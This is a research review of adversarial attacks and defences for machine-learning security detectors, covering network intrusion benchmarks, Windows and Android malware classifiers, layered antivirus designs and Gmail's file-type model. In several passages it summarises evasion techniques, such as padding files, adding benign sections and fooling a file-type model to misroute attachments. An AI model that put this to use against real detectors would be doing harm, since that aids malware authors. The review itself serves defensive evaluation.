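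Cleaning is easier to justify for program files, because a defender can delete content that is usually unused, such as the overlay, from the copy that the classifier reads. Nobody runs that copy, so a mistake can't break the program. However, deleting the overlay could remove evidence when malware keeps data there, and an attacker who knows about the filter can put the added content in a new section instead.

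## Does resistance to altered attacks help against new ones?

Adversarial training, certificates and input screening all concern altered versions of attacks that the defender already knows. Networks also face zero-day attacks, which defenders have never seen. Labelled examples of these are scarce, so some researchers use perturbed versions of known attacks as substitutes. They assume that if a detector still recognises an attack after someone has changed its packet sizes and timings, it has learned what attacks look like in general and should also catch new ones.

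Zaro originally planned to use perturbed attacks as substitutes for new ones, and to include attack families missing from the training data only to check that the two behaved alike. They didn't, and the mismatch became the subject of Zaro's single-author preprint.

### Leaving out one attack family at a time

Zaro grouped the attacks in the corrected CIC-IDS2017 data into six families: denial of service from one machine (DoS), denial of service from many machines (DDoS), port scans, password guessing, botnet traffic and attacks on web applications. Zaro trained the detectors on benign traffic and five of the families, leaving out each family in turn, then set the threshold for 1% false positives and measured how much of the missing family each detector caught.

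The study compares this with how well detectors trained on all six families caught altered attacks. The attacks could change 42 features within a budget of up to 0.2, and the comparison uses the most damaging attack. Besides the two tree ensembles, Zaro tested a small convolutional network (1D-CNN) and a transformer designed for tables (FT-Transformer). The table gives detection rates in percent, averaged over five random seeds.

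| Detector | Known attacks, unaltered | Known attacks, altered | Unseen families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0 | 99.7 | 76.2 |
| XGBoost | 100.0 | 99.7 | 40.2 |
| 1D-CNN | 99.9 | 90.9 | 25.8 |
| FT-Transformer | 99.9 | 94.6 | 22.8 |

Robustness therefore overstates the detection of unseen families by 24 to 72 percentage points. It also doesn't reliably predict which detectors will catch more unseen traffic. The tree ensembles beat the neural networks on both measures, but XGBoost catches only about half as much unseen traffic as the random forest, despite being as robust.

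Robustness doesn't predict detection of unseen attack families any better at a larger budget. At a budget of 0.5, the most damaging attacks cut detection to 18.7% for the 1D-CNN and 66.7% for the FT-Transformer, while both tree ensembles stayed above 99%. The 1D-CNN's robustness is then lower than its detection of unseen families, and the other three detectors' robustness is still far higher than theirs. Blends of flows from two known attack families were also a poor substitute for new attacks, since the detectors caught between 71% and 95% of the blends.

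Zaro also ran Kantchelian and colleagues' exact search on the tree ensembles, using up to 200 flows per family and seed, to rule out a weak attack. At a budget of 0.2, the search proved that at least 99.8% of flows could not evade the random forest and that practically none could evade XGBoost. A heuristic search had put the share that could not evade slightly lower, at 99.7%, although an exact search should find at least as many evasions if both cover the same flows within the same limits. The difference is at most 0.3 points, which is too small to explain the gap.

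### Why a new attack can be so different

A perturbed attack stays close to the known attack it was made from. A budget of 0.2 typically lets a feature change by a factor of up to 1.9, so a mean packet length of 400 bytes could become anything from about 210 to 760 bytes. A port scan sends a packet or two to each port to see which ones respond, so its flows carry almost no data. No small change to a flood of web requests produces such a flow. A detector can therefore resist every small change to the floods it knows without having learned anything about scans.

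The results for each family fit this explanation, although the last two rows come from too few flows to support conclusions about those families. Detection rates are in percent.

| Family left out | Test flows per seed | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoS | 5,000 | 98.8 | 97.9 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| DDoS | 5,000 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Port scans | 2,309 | 48.1 | 9.7 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
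| Password guessing | 2,080 | 57.3 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| Botnet | 221 | 94.0 | 20.6 | 28.5 | 17.6 |
| Web attacks | 32 | 58.8 | 8.7 | 16.3 | 6.2 |

Every detector caught the unseen DDoS traffic, probably because it resembles the DoS traffic still in the training data. But the neural networks missed about 96% of unseen DoS traffic, even though they had trained on DDoS traffic.

Whether a detector catches a new attack can also depend on which flows happen to enter its training sample. The random forest caught more than 80% of unseen port scans with two of the random seeds, but only 23 to 26% with the other three.

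The strict limit on false alarms explains some of the misses. XGBoost's area under the ROC curve for unseen port scans was 0.949, so it usually scored a scan higher than a benign flow. But a scan had to score higher than about 99% of benign flows to raise an alert, and only 10% did.

The two anomaly detectors that Zaro tested caught just 10.5% and 4.6% of attacks on average at the same limit, even though they learn only from benign traffic and don't need examples of attacks. Benign traffic includes many odd flows, and most attacks looked less unusual than the oddest 1% of benign flows. Zaro also trained the tree ensembles to distinguish the known families and to flag flows that they could not confidently classify as benign. This raised XGBoost's detection of unseen families to 52.7% but lowered the random forest's to 67.0%.

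### How far the result extends

Zaro repeated the experiment on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a second benchmark with similar attacks, using three detectors and three seeds. The random forest caught 83.3% of unseen families, XGBoost 71.0% and the 1D-CNN 28.5%, while all three caught at least 96.3% of altered known attacks. The gap between altered and unseen attacks was smaller than on the first benchmark for the two tree ensembles, but not for the 1D-CNN. Both tree ensembles caught all the unseen password guessing, although XGBoost had caught only 4.2% of it on the first benchmark. The name of an attack family is therefore a poor guide to how much the attack will differ from a detector's training data.

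These attacks changed feature tables rather than packets, but the gap remained between 24 and 70 points when Zaro recalculated the dependent fields after every change. The attacks on the neural networks were heuristic, so stronger ones might lower the networks' robustness scores and narrow the gap. Six attack families from a laboratory network are also a small sample of the forms a new attack might take.

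The study shows that a high robustness score is poor evidence that a detector can catch new attacks. Because it included no hardened detectors, it does not show whether adversarial training would improve or weaken that ability.

### What detectors learn from flawed datasets

Robustness scores also depend on the traffic in the benchmark. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, found serious errors in the original CIC-IDS2017 data. First, CICFlowMeter ended a TCP flow at the first packet with a FIN flag. That flag means only that one side has finished sending, and the connection stays open until the other side sends one too. The tool turned the leftover packets, usually two, into a separate flow with the same label. These fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset and as much as half of some attack classes.

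The second error was in the labels. The dataset's creators labelled flows by address and time, so a connection from an attacking machine counted as an attack even if the attacker sent no data. When Engelen and colleagues separated these failed attempts from actual attacks, the class for password guessing on websites shrank from 1,365 flows to 151. In the original data, a random forest had learned to recognise botnet traffic partly by the packets that reset a connection, so it was detecting failed connections. After both corrections, its F1 score on botnet traffic rose from 0.60 to 0.99. Its overall accuracy was 99% before and after, so accuracy alone did not reveal the problem.

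These errors make robustness figures from the original data hard to interpret. An attacker has no reason to disguise the last two packets of a connection, or a connection that carried no attack. If such flows make up a large part of an attack class, robust accuracy partly measures how hard those flows are to alter.

Zaro used the corrected versions of both benchmarks from *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022). The corrections improve the labels and flow records, but they don't change how the creators generated the traffic. *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) reports that every DoS attack in CIC-IDS2017 requested the same web page. In 97% of these flows, the server's reply was within 1% of 11,595 bytes, and no benign flow had a reply of that size.

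A detector can therefore recognise these attacks by the size of one web page, which may make it look more robust than it is. Zaro's attacks can't disguise that size because they can't change the victim's replies, but a real attacker could request a different page. Zaro suggests that the tree ensembles may be robust because they rely on features the attacker can't control, but does not check this.

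An artefact can also make attacks look too effective. In the UNSW-NB15 dataset, the protocol and the packets' time-to-live values separate benign from malicious traffic with 98% accuracy. Flood and colleagues evaded every model they tested on it by changing those features to benign-looking values, without using gradients. A more sophisticated attack by Sheatsley and colleagues had succeeded only 16.6% of the time against a decision tree. When such a simple change always works, the dataset can't show which attack is stronger or how a detector would fare without the artefact.

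### Near-copies in training and test data

Automated attack tools send repetitive traffic, so datasets contain many nearly identical flows. Flood and colleagues grouped the flows of each attack class in CIC-IDS2017 into clusters and compared random pairs. In the most uniform cluster of each class, 99% of port-scan pairs and all SSH password-guessing pairs were similar enough to count as functionally identical. *When Simple Model Just Works* (2025), a study of traffic classification, found that simple distance-based methods did better on datasets with more duplicates, because copies of the same flow ended up in both training and test data.

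Zaro removed exact duplicates, about 18% of the flows, but near-copies remained. If a test flow has a near-copy in the training data, a small perturbation may leave it close to that copy. High robustness may then mean only that the detector recognises slightly altered versions of its training flows.

To reduce this effect, Zaro trained three of the detectors on the earliest 70% of each family's flows and tested them on the rest. The 1D-CNN's robustness fell from 90.9% to 80.3%, while the tree ensembles lost less than two points. Detection of unseen families also fell, so the gap was still 29 to 62 points. But the later flows may still come from the same attack session as the earlier ones. A stricter test would keep each session entirely in either the training or the test data, which Zaro leaves to future work.

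Dataset artefacts can also inflate scores for detecting new attacks. CADE, the detector of unfamiliar traffic that researchers used in tests of BARS and MARS, scored an F1 of 0.87 on unseen SSH password guessing in CSE-CIC-IDS2018. That test included timestamps, and each attack in the dataset took place within a short period. When Flood and colleagues removed the timestamps and used the corrected data, the score fell to zero. The score stayed above 0.99 on two other unseen attacks, so CADE did not depend on timestamps in every case.

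### Moving to another network

Holding out an attack family tests a detector on a new attack within the same network. Detectors often have to work on a network other than the one they were trained on, where their shortcuts may no longer apply. For example, Flood and colleagues could identify one DoS tool in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 almost perfectly from the initial TCP window size, but the same feature identified none of that tool's flows in CIC-IDS2017.

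In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) tested this on industrial networks, which connect equipment such as sensors and controllers. They trained four small models on one dataset, Edge-IIoTset, and tested them without retraining on two others, Gotham and WUSTL-IIoT. The table shows F1 scores when each test network keeps its natural share of attacks. The last row gives calculated scores for a detector that flags every flow.

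| Model | Same network | Gotham | WUSTL-IIoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.972 | 0.180 | 0.134 |
| Simple neural network | 0.972 | 0.253 | 0.104 |
| Convolutional network | 0.971 | 0.192 | 0.102 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 0.971 | 0.275 | 0.093 |
| Flag everything | – | 0.192 | 0.136 |

On WUSTL-IIoT, all four models did worse than flagging everything would have. The decision tree came close to flagging everything, and its precision and detection rate imply that it flagged about 99% of benign traffic. On Gotham, even the best model, the LSTM, flagged about a third of benign traffic and missed 39% of attacks.

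Hakim and colleagues traced much of the failure to port numbers. They had grouped ports into four broad categories so that the models could not memorise exact port numbers, but the models relied on the categories instead. The decision tree's most influential feature was a missing destination port, which occurred in 40.5% of attack traffic on the training network but only 0.42% on Gotham and 0.09% on WUSTL-IIoT.

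The comparison probably exaggerates how badly a full detector would transfer, because only 16 features were available for all three datasets. WUSTL-IIoT also had no data for four of these, the TCP flags. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) also found sharp drops in performance between UNSW-NB15 and another dataset, TON_IoT, whichever was used for training, but it used only seven shared features.

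Robustness didn't predict which models would transfer best. When Hakim and colleagues attacked each model using only its verdicts, the decision tree and the convolutional network lost about 45 points of accuracy. The other two models lost 88, though they did best on Gotham. This is weak evidence, because the test used only 100 flows and one run. They also mention no limit on the size of the changes, so the results may show how easily the search found an evasion of any size rather than how well each model resists small changes.

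Labelled traffic from the new network helped some models. Retraining the decision tree with 14,805 flows from Gotham raised its F1 score there from 0.170 to 0.638, but smaller samples made no difference. The LSTM scored 0.585 with 2,961 flows but only 0.429 with 14,805. The convolutional network did not improve at any sample size.

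## What do these defences cost, and do they work inside a real security product?

Nearly everything a deployed detector examines is benign, so even a small rise in its false positive rate produces many false alarms. Suppose a detector examines 10 million benign events a day. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it raises 10,000 false alarms. If a defence against altered inputs increases the rate to 0.3%, the detector raises 20,000 more each day. Checking the extra alarms at five minutes each would occupy about 208 analysts working eight-hour days.

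The benefit to the company depends on how many attacks there are. If the traffic also contains 1,000 malicious events a day and the defence raises detection from 90% to 95%, the company catches 50 more attacks but gets 400 extra false alarms for each one. The share of alarms that are genuine falls from 8.3% to 3.1%.

Some of the screens for flow records would raise far more false alarms at this volume of ten million ordinary records a day. The learned rules that Sheatsley and colleagues tested rejected 1.7% of ordinary records in one dataset, which would mean 170,000 false alarms a day. Olukola and Rahimi set the AMDS threshold for 10% false positives, which would mean a million a day.

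A defender can instead hold the false positive rate fixed, but the classifier then misses more malware. When Lucas and colleagues trained MalConv on three attacks at once, its detection rate on unaltered malware fell by five percentage points, while the success rate of Disp, an attack that moves code around within a program, fell from 90% to 14%. If attackers used only Disp, the hardened network would catch more malware overall only when they applied it to more than about 6% of their files.

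### Thirty detectors on the same data

Most studies of these defences use their own data and attacks, so their results are hard to compare. For EXE-Bench, Ponte and colleagues trained 30 Windows malware detectors on the same 600,000 programs, all from 2017 or earlier, and gave each detector four scores between 0 and 1:

- **Accuracy** is the F1 score on other programs from the same period.
- **Later data** is the F1 score on programs dated 2019 to 2022, with each period weighted by its number of files.
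- **Robustness** is the share of altered malware that the detector still catches, averaged over attacks that change more and more bytes.
- **Speed** is e^(−t), where t is the average number of seconds the detector needs per file on a processor without a graphics card.

The overall score is the average of the four. To measure robustness, the team altered 5,000 unpacked programs by overwriting the old DOS header, inserting content after the headers, or using GAMMA to add sections from benign programs. The largest alterations added megabytes. Each attack could query its target up to 500 times.

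The table shows seven of the detectors, with the speed scores converted back into seconds. BBDnn is a byte-level convolutional network that reads only about 100 KB of each file.

| Detector | Overall | Accuracy | Later data | Robustness | Speed | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, EMBER features | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| BBDnn | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
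| BBDnn, chunk votes | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| BBDnn, random deletion | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| MalConv | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| MalConv, chunk votes | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| MalConv, random deletion | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 1.7 |

The boosted trees perform best on everything except speed, although they have no special defence and use a 2018 feature set. MalConv is just as accurate on programs from the training period but much worse on later programs and on altered ones. Ponte and colleagues conclude that hand-designed features still have an advantage over learning from raw bytes, at least with a training set of this size.

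BBDnn's high robustness is less convincing. BBDnn reads only part of each file, and Ponte and colleagues point out that much of the content GAMMA adds may lie outside that part, where it can't affect the score. Malicious content there can't affect the score either.

Classifying 10 million files a day would need about 16 computers like the one in the test for the boosted trees, and about 190 for the deletion-smoothed MalConv. Certifying the verdicts would take even longer, because the benchmark used only 100 shortened copies of each file, while RS-Del, the original deletion method, needs 5,000. If the time grows in proportion to the number of copies, one certified verdict would take about 83 seconds on the same processor.

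The ranking also depends heavily on the weight given to speed. When speed is scored as e^(−t), a detector that takes three seconds loses almost a quarter of the possible overall score. When Ponte and colleagues left speed out, the deletion-smoothed BBDnn rose from 22nd place to 4th. The ranking without speed may be more useful to the operator of a mail server, which can hold a message for a few seconds, than to the maker of an antivirus program that checks files as people open them.

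The scores on later data reflect both the passage of time and a change of source. The later programs come from a different collection, with malware from seven families, and their dates come from timestamps that malware authors can forge. The six best detectors' scores also rose and fell from one period to the next rather than declining steadily.

### Do the low scores refute the certificates?

Both certified versions of MalConv have lower robustness scores than the ordinary version, but this doesn't show that their guarantees failed, because EXE-Bench averages over changes far larger than RS-Del can certify. If the benchmark's attacks range up to 2 million bytes, RS-Del's maximum certified radius of 138 bytes, at 99.5% deletion, covers less than 0.01% of that range. A detector that caught every altered file within that radius and none beyond it would then have a robustness score of almost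 zero.

Chunk voting covers larger changes, but its guarantee ends when the added content is about as large as the original program. Ponte and colleagues also give 32,768 bytes as an example chunk size, while Gibert and colleagues used 512 bytes in their main tests. Larger chunks produce fewer votes, so an attacker has fewer to change. These differences could explain why chunk voting did so much better in the earlier tests.

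Two features of the benchmark favour the certified detectors. The team tested them only on files it had altered to fool other detectors, because attacking them directly would have taken too much computation. It also left them on their ordinary majority vote while setting the other detectors to a false positive rate of 1%, and a detector that raises more false alarms tends to catch more altered malware. However, the team had to cut files short to fit the deletion-smoothed detectors into memory, so these weren't exact copies of the original method.

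The scores show that a valid certificate for small changes offers little protection against an attacker who adds a megabyte. Ponte and colleagues suggest that voting can even make such attacks easier. Each vote depends on a small part of the file, and after the attack many of those parts contain only benign code.

Ponte and colleagues left adversarial training out of their benchmark, so it can't be compared with the other defences there. They report that the fastest published method took 5.7 days for three passes through fewer than 300,000 programs, and their own training set was twice as large. The code for the training attacks was also unavailable or incomplete.

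### Three layers of defence

Antivirus products don't rely on a single classifier. Vendors keep their designs secret, so Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, built their own system, OBELISK, from what vendors have disclosed. It examines a file in up to three stages:

1. **Signatures** block files that match any of 236 public rules, and a list of known Windows files lets those through. The team had discarded every rule that flagged a benign file in the training data.
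2. **A static model** made of boosted trees estimates the probability of malware from EMBER's features.
3. **An emulator** runs the program in a simulated version of Windows, and a transformer called Nebula classifies the resulting record of its behaviour.

Emulating a file takes about 8.1 seconds, while extracting its static features takes about 0.26 seconds, so the main design choice is which files to emulate. The standard version emulates every file that the first two stages haven't blocked or recognised as a known Windows file. The filtered versions emulate only files for which the static model's estimate is uncertain, as defined by a cut-off δ. If δ is 3.7%, a file with an estimated malware probability of 3.7% or less passes as benign, one with at least 96.3% is blocked, and only the files in between are emulated.

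The team compared the standard version with 36 filtered ones, all set as close as possible to a 1% false positive rate. The standard version took at least four seconds per file on average, about ten times as long as most of the others, because about half of the test files were benign and nearly all of those went through emulation. On live traffic, where most files are benign, the average would approach eight seconds unless the list of known files cleared most of them. At eight seconds each, 10 million files a day would require more than 900 emulators running continuously.

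Filtering had little effect on ordinary detection. One version that filtered both its training data and its test files caught about 96% of malware with a false positive rate of roughly 1%. Detection on unaltered files improved as fewer files reached the emulator, because Nebula was less accurate than the static model.

### What the attacker knows about the layers

The team then altered 700 malicious programs, either by appending bytes or by adding sections from benign software, and varied what the attacker knew. They counted an attack as successful if any altered version of a program evaded the whole system.

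In the standard version, signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker didn't know the rules, but only about 25% when the attacker could check altered files against them. The share stayed at about 75% when the attacker knew the static model but not the rules.

The 75% figure is partly due to the attacker not knowing the signatures. Signatures correctly classified about 13% of the unaltered test files. If nearly all of those files were malicious, the signatures matched somewhat more than a quarter of ordinary malware, close to the 25% they stopped once the attacker knew them. The additional matches in the 75% figure probably came from the attacker's alterations, since sections copied from other software can trigger a signature. Vendors often install signatures on customers' computers, where attackers can study them, so 25% seems the safer figure for planning.

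Filtering saves time, but a malicious file that brings the static model's estimate below δ passes as benign and never reaches the emulator. With δ at 3.7%, some attacks defeated the entire system this way. The emulation stage was also weaker when the team trained it only on files on which the static model was uncertain. At the same δ, Nebula trained on 3,373 behaviour reports instead of 67,611, and it stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it.

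The standard version was the most robust under nearly every assumption about the attacker's knowledge. The filtered versions were most robust at intermediate values of δ, about 0.3% to 0.5%. At 0.3%, even the family of systems trained on the least data had an average attack detection rate less than ten points below the standard version's. Moderate filtering is therefore a reasonable compromise for a product that can't delay every file by several seconds.

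Attacks can also slow the system down without evading it. Added content makes feature extraction take longer, and a file that gets past the first two stages triggers emulation. Ponte and colleagues suggest that an attacker might deliberately overload the emulator, but they leave this to future work.

Their figures probably overstate the robustness of all these systems. None of the attacks tried to fool the emulator, and none used the complete system's verdict to search for changes, because each query could take several seconds. The team also left out files that failed during processing, but a real product has to return a verdict on those too. Such failures are common, as only 78,084 of the 100,212 training programs produced successful emulation reports. Blocking every failed file would raise many false alarms, while allowing them all would give attackers another way to evade detection.

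### A weak component in Gmail

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) tested an actual product, Gmail. Gmail scans attachments with different malware detectors for different file types, such as PDF documents and Windows programs. It chooses the detector partly by using Magika, a small neural network that identifies a file's type. The study examined what happens when an attacker fools Magika instead of the malware detector behind it. A malicious PDF that looks like another file type to Magika may go to a scanner that isn't designed to recognise malicious PDFs.

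Magika was easy to attack partly because Google had published the same model that Gmail used, so attackers could compute its gradients. The model also read only 1,536 bytes of each file, so changing a few of them could have a large effect. In tests on seven common formats, changing 13 bytes made Magika misidentify 90% of files without changing their format or function. With Gmail's permission, the researchers also sent one altered malicious PDF to their own account, and it arrived. That file also had to get past signatures and other file-type checks, so the 90% isn't the success rate against Gmail as a whole.

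Training a private copy of the model from a different random starting point reduced the success rate of ten-byte attacks from about 90% to 35%, but attackers could recover most of the difference by fooling several substitute models at once. Changing which bytes the private copy reads had the same weakness.

Adversarial training against changes of up to ten bytes lowered accuracy on unaltered files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15-byte changes lowered it to below 90%. At 10 million files a day, a two-point loss means 200,000 more files are assigned the wrong type each day. Attacks that changed more bytes than the training covered still succeeded almost every time.

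Google's deployed defence scrambles the input with a secret key before it reaches the model. It uses AES, a standard encryption method that mixes 16-byte blocks over several rounds. Many rounds would hide the patterns the model needs, so the defence uses only one. Attackers can train substitute models with their own keys, but because those models learn from differently scrambled data, examples that fool them rarely fool the model that uses the secret key. An attacker who trained 512 substitutes and changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

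This protection depends on secrecy, as OBELISK's signatures do. Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the method but not the key or the model's parameters. They acknowledge that an attacker could still succeed with full access, enough queries or enough changed bytes. They aimed to ensure that the file-type model is no longer the weakest part of the system. For that purpose, a defence with no guarantee may be better than one that misidentifies hundreds of thousands of ordinary files.

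### What do real attackers do?

A defence's value also depends on how often attackers use the methods it stops. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradient calculations. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the system could not confidently classify 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a small number of the others and found tricks attackers have used for decades.

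In a 2021 contest, participants had to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they couldn't see, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first, so query count is a poor measure of how much work an attack takes. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three reported any cost in money, and none counted human effort.

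They also describe Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The early layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and only a few events reach the deep-learning models at the end. Because the system's response is delayed and depends on several layers, an attacker learns little from it about any one model.

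This evidence doesn't prove that attackers never use gradients, and Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't yet prove it. An incident database contains only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. The phishing sample consists of pages that the detector couldn't classify with confidence. The detector would confidently classify a well-made adversarial page as benign, so the experts would never have seen it.

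The case that gradient attacks are impractical is stronger for network intrusion detection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that simple changes made without knowledge of the model are the more practical threat, because outsiders can't access a deployed detector's gradients and the detector isn't built to answer their queries.

Malware authors are in a better position, because public scanners give them feedback. According to *Trident* (2026), they often submit early versions of a program to services such as VirusTotal and revise it until no product detects it. This is a search against the detector's output, much like the query attacks in research, and it doesn't need gradients. Microsoft describes attackers who impersonated businesses to obtain trusted certificates, another method that needs no machine learning.

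Such searches can work even when the attacker sees only a verdict. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) trained an attack on a substitute detector to learn which pieces of benign code to add to an Android app and when to submit the result. The attack then evaded seven detectors 78.8% of the time on average, without seeing their scores, features or training data. This shows that hiding a model's gradients and scores doesn't make it safe, although the attack is a research tool and not evidence of what criminals do.

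Academic threat models are therefore incomplete in some respects and too strong in another, because white-box attacks assume more knowledge than most attackers have. Defenders can still use these attacks as stress tests, and attackers who download a published model, as they could with Magika, do have that knowledge.

The more serious problem seems to be that many threat models limit the attacker to small changes, while real attackers can write a new phishing page, add megabytes to a program or target another part of the product. Resistance to small changes is weak evidence of resistance to these attacks, just as robustness in Zaro's study didn't predict the detection of unseen attack families.

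Apruzzese and colleagues argue that practitioners haven't made these defences a priority because real attackers use simple tactics. They recommend threat models based on cost, including the cost of human work, and they see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge. Gmail's secret key is one such defence.

### Updates can undo a defence

A defence also has to keep working after the detector is updated. Malware and benign software both change, so the data a deployed model receives gradually become less like its training data, a problem called concept drift. Attackers cause part of this drift by revising programs that detectors catch. The usual remedy is active learning, in which experts label a selection of new files and the developer retrains the model with them. *Trident* notes that the labelling makes this slow and expensive. Developers can retrain on a fixed schedule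 or only when a test detects drift. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares both options with never retraining.

Computing time depends on the type of model. In EXE-Bench, extracting features from 600,000 programs and training the boosted trees took about seven hours, of which training took only four minutes. Because the features of old files don't change, an update needs feature extraction only for the new files. MalConv took almost 20 hours and has to be trained from scratch for each update. Hardening it with GreedyBlock took Lucas and colleagues about 258 hours, more than a third of a monthly update cycle.

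Hardening a detector once and then updating it as usual doesn't work well. McFadden and colleagues found that active learning restored a hardened Android malware detector's performance on new apps but weakened its resistance to attack. Retraining on altered as well as unaltered samples at each update preserved both performance and resistance. The defender therefore has to generate new attacks for every update, as well as label new files.

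The attackers' methods change as well. McFadden and colleagues trained one detector against their own attack and another against the code-copying attack by Pierazzi and colleagues. The first detector kept the success rate of both attacks below 17%, while the second was more than five times as vulnerable to McFadden and colleagues' attack. But even the better training gave less protection when the attacker could use pieces of code that the defender hadn't used.

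Some detectors are designed to cope with drift. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, studied one called AdvDA, which learns from many older labelled files and a few recent ones. Its main network learns to classify both groups, while a second network is trained to distinguish old files from new ones using the main network's internal features. The main network is also trained to make old and new files indistinguishable in those features, so that what it learns from old malware also applies to new malware.

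The researchers updated AdvDA over five monthly periods and attacked it in two ways. PGD changed the input features directly, with full knowledge of the model. MalGuise changed the structure of the program's code while preserving its function, and used only the detector's scores. The table gives the best success rates after training on examples from the same attack:

| Altered samples in training | PGD succeeds | MalGuise succeeds |
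|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13% |
| Recent files only | 28.6% | 5.1% |
| Older and recent files | 3.2% | 3.2% |

Against PGD, the defender had to alter both groups of files. Against MalGuise, altering the older files added little protection, reduced malware detection by 32 to 44%, and made training take 76.8 times as long. Training on one attack gave no protection against the other.

Only MalGuise produces working programs, so its 13% success rate is better evidence of what an attacker could achieve than PGD's 100%. Training on altered versions of recent files looks like the best choice for this detector, because it cut MalGuise's success rate by more than half and left ordinary detection about as good as before.

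An update can also make a classifier miss attacks it used to catch, even if it improves robustness on average. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) found that when a more robust image classifier replaced a less robust one, the new model failed on roughly 2 to 6% of inputs whose altered versions the old one had classified correctly. Suppose a malware detector resists 800 of 1,000 altered files before an update and 850 afterwards. If 4% of the 1,000 files are lost in the same way, the detector now misses 40 that it used to catch, although it catches 90 others for the first time.

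For a security product, those 40 files matter more than the average suggests, because an attacker who kept earlier failed attempts can submit them again. A vendor can look for such losses by testing each new version on an archive of altered files that the old version caught. Testing on the archive won't expose new weaknesses, so the vendor also has to attack the new version directly before releasing it.
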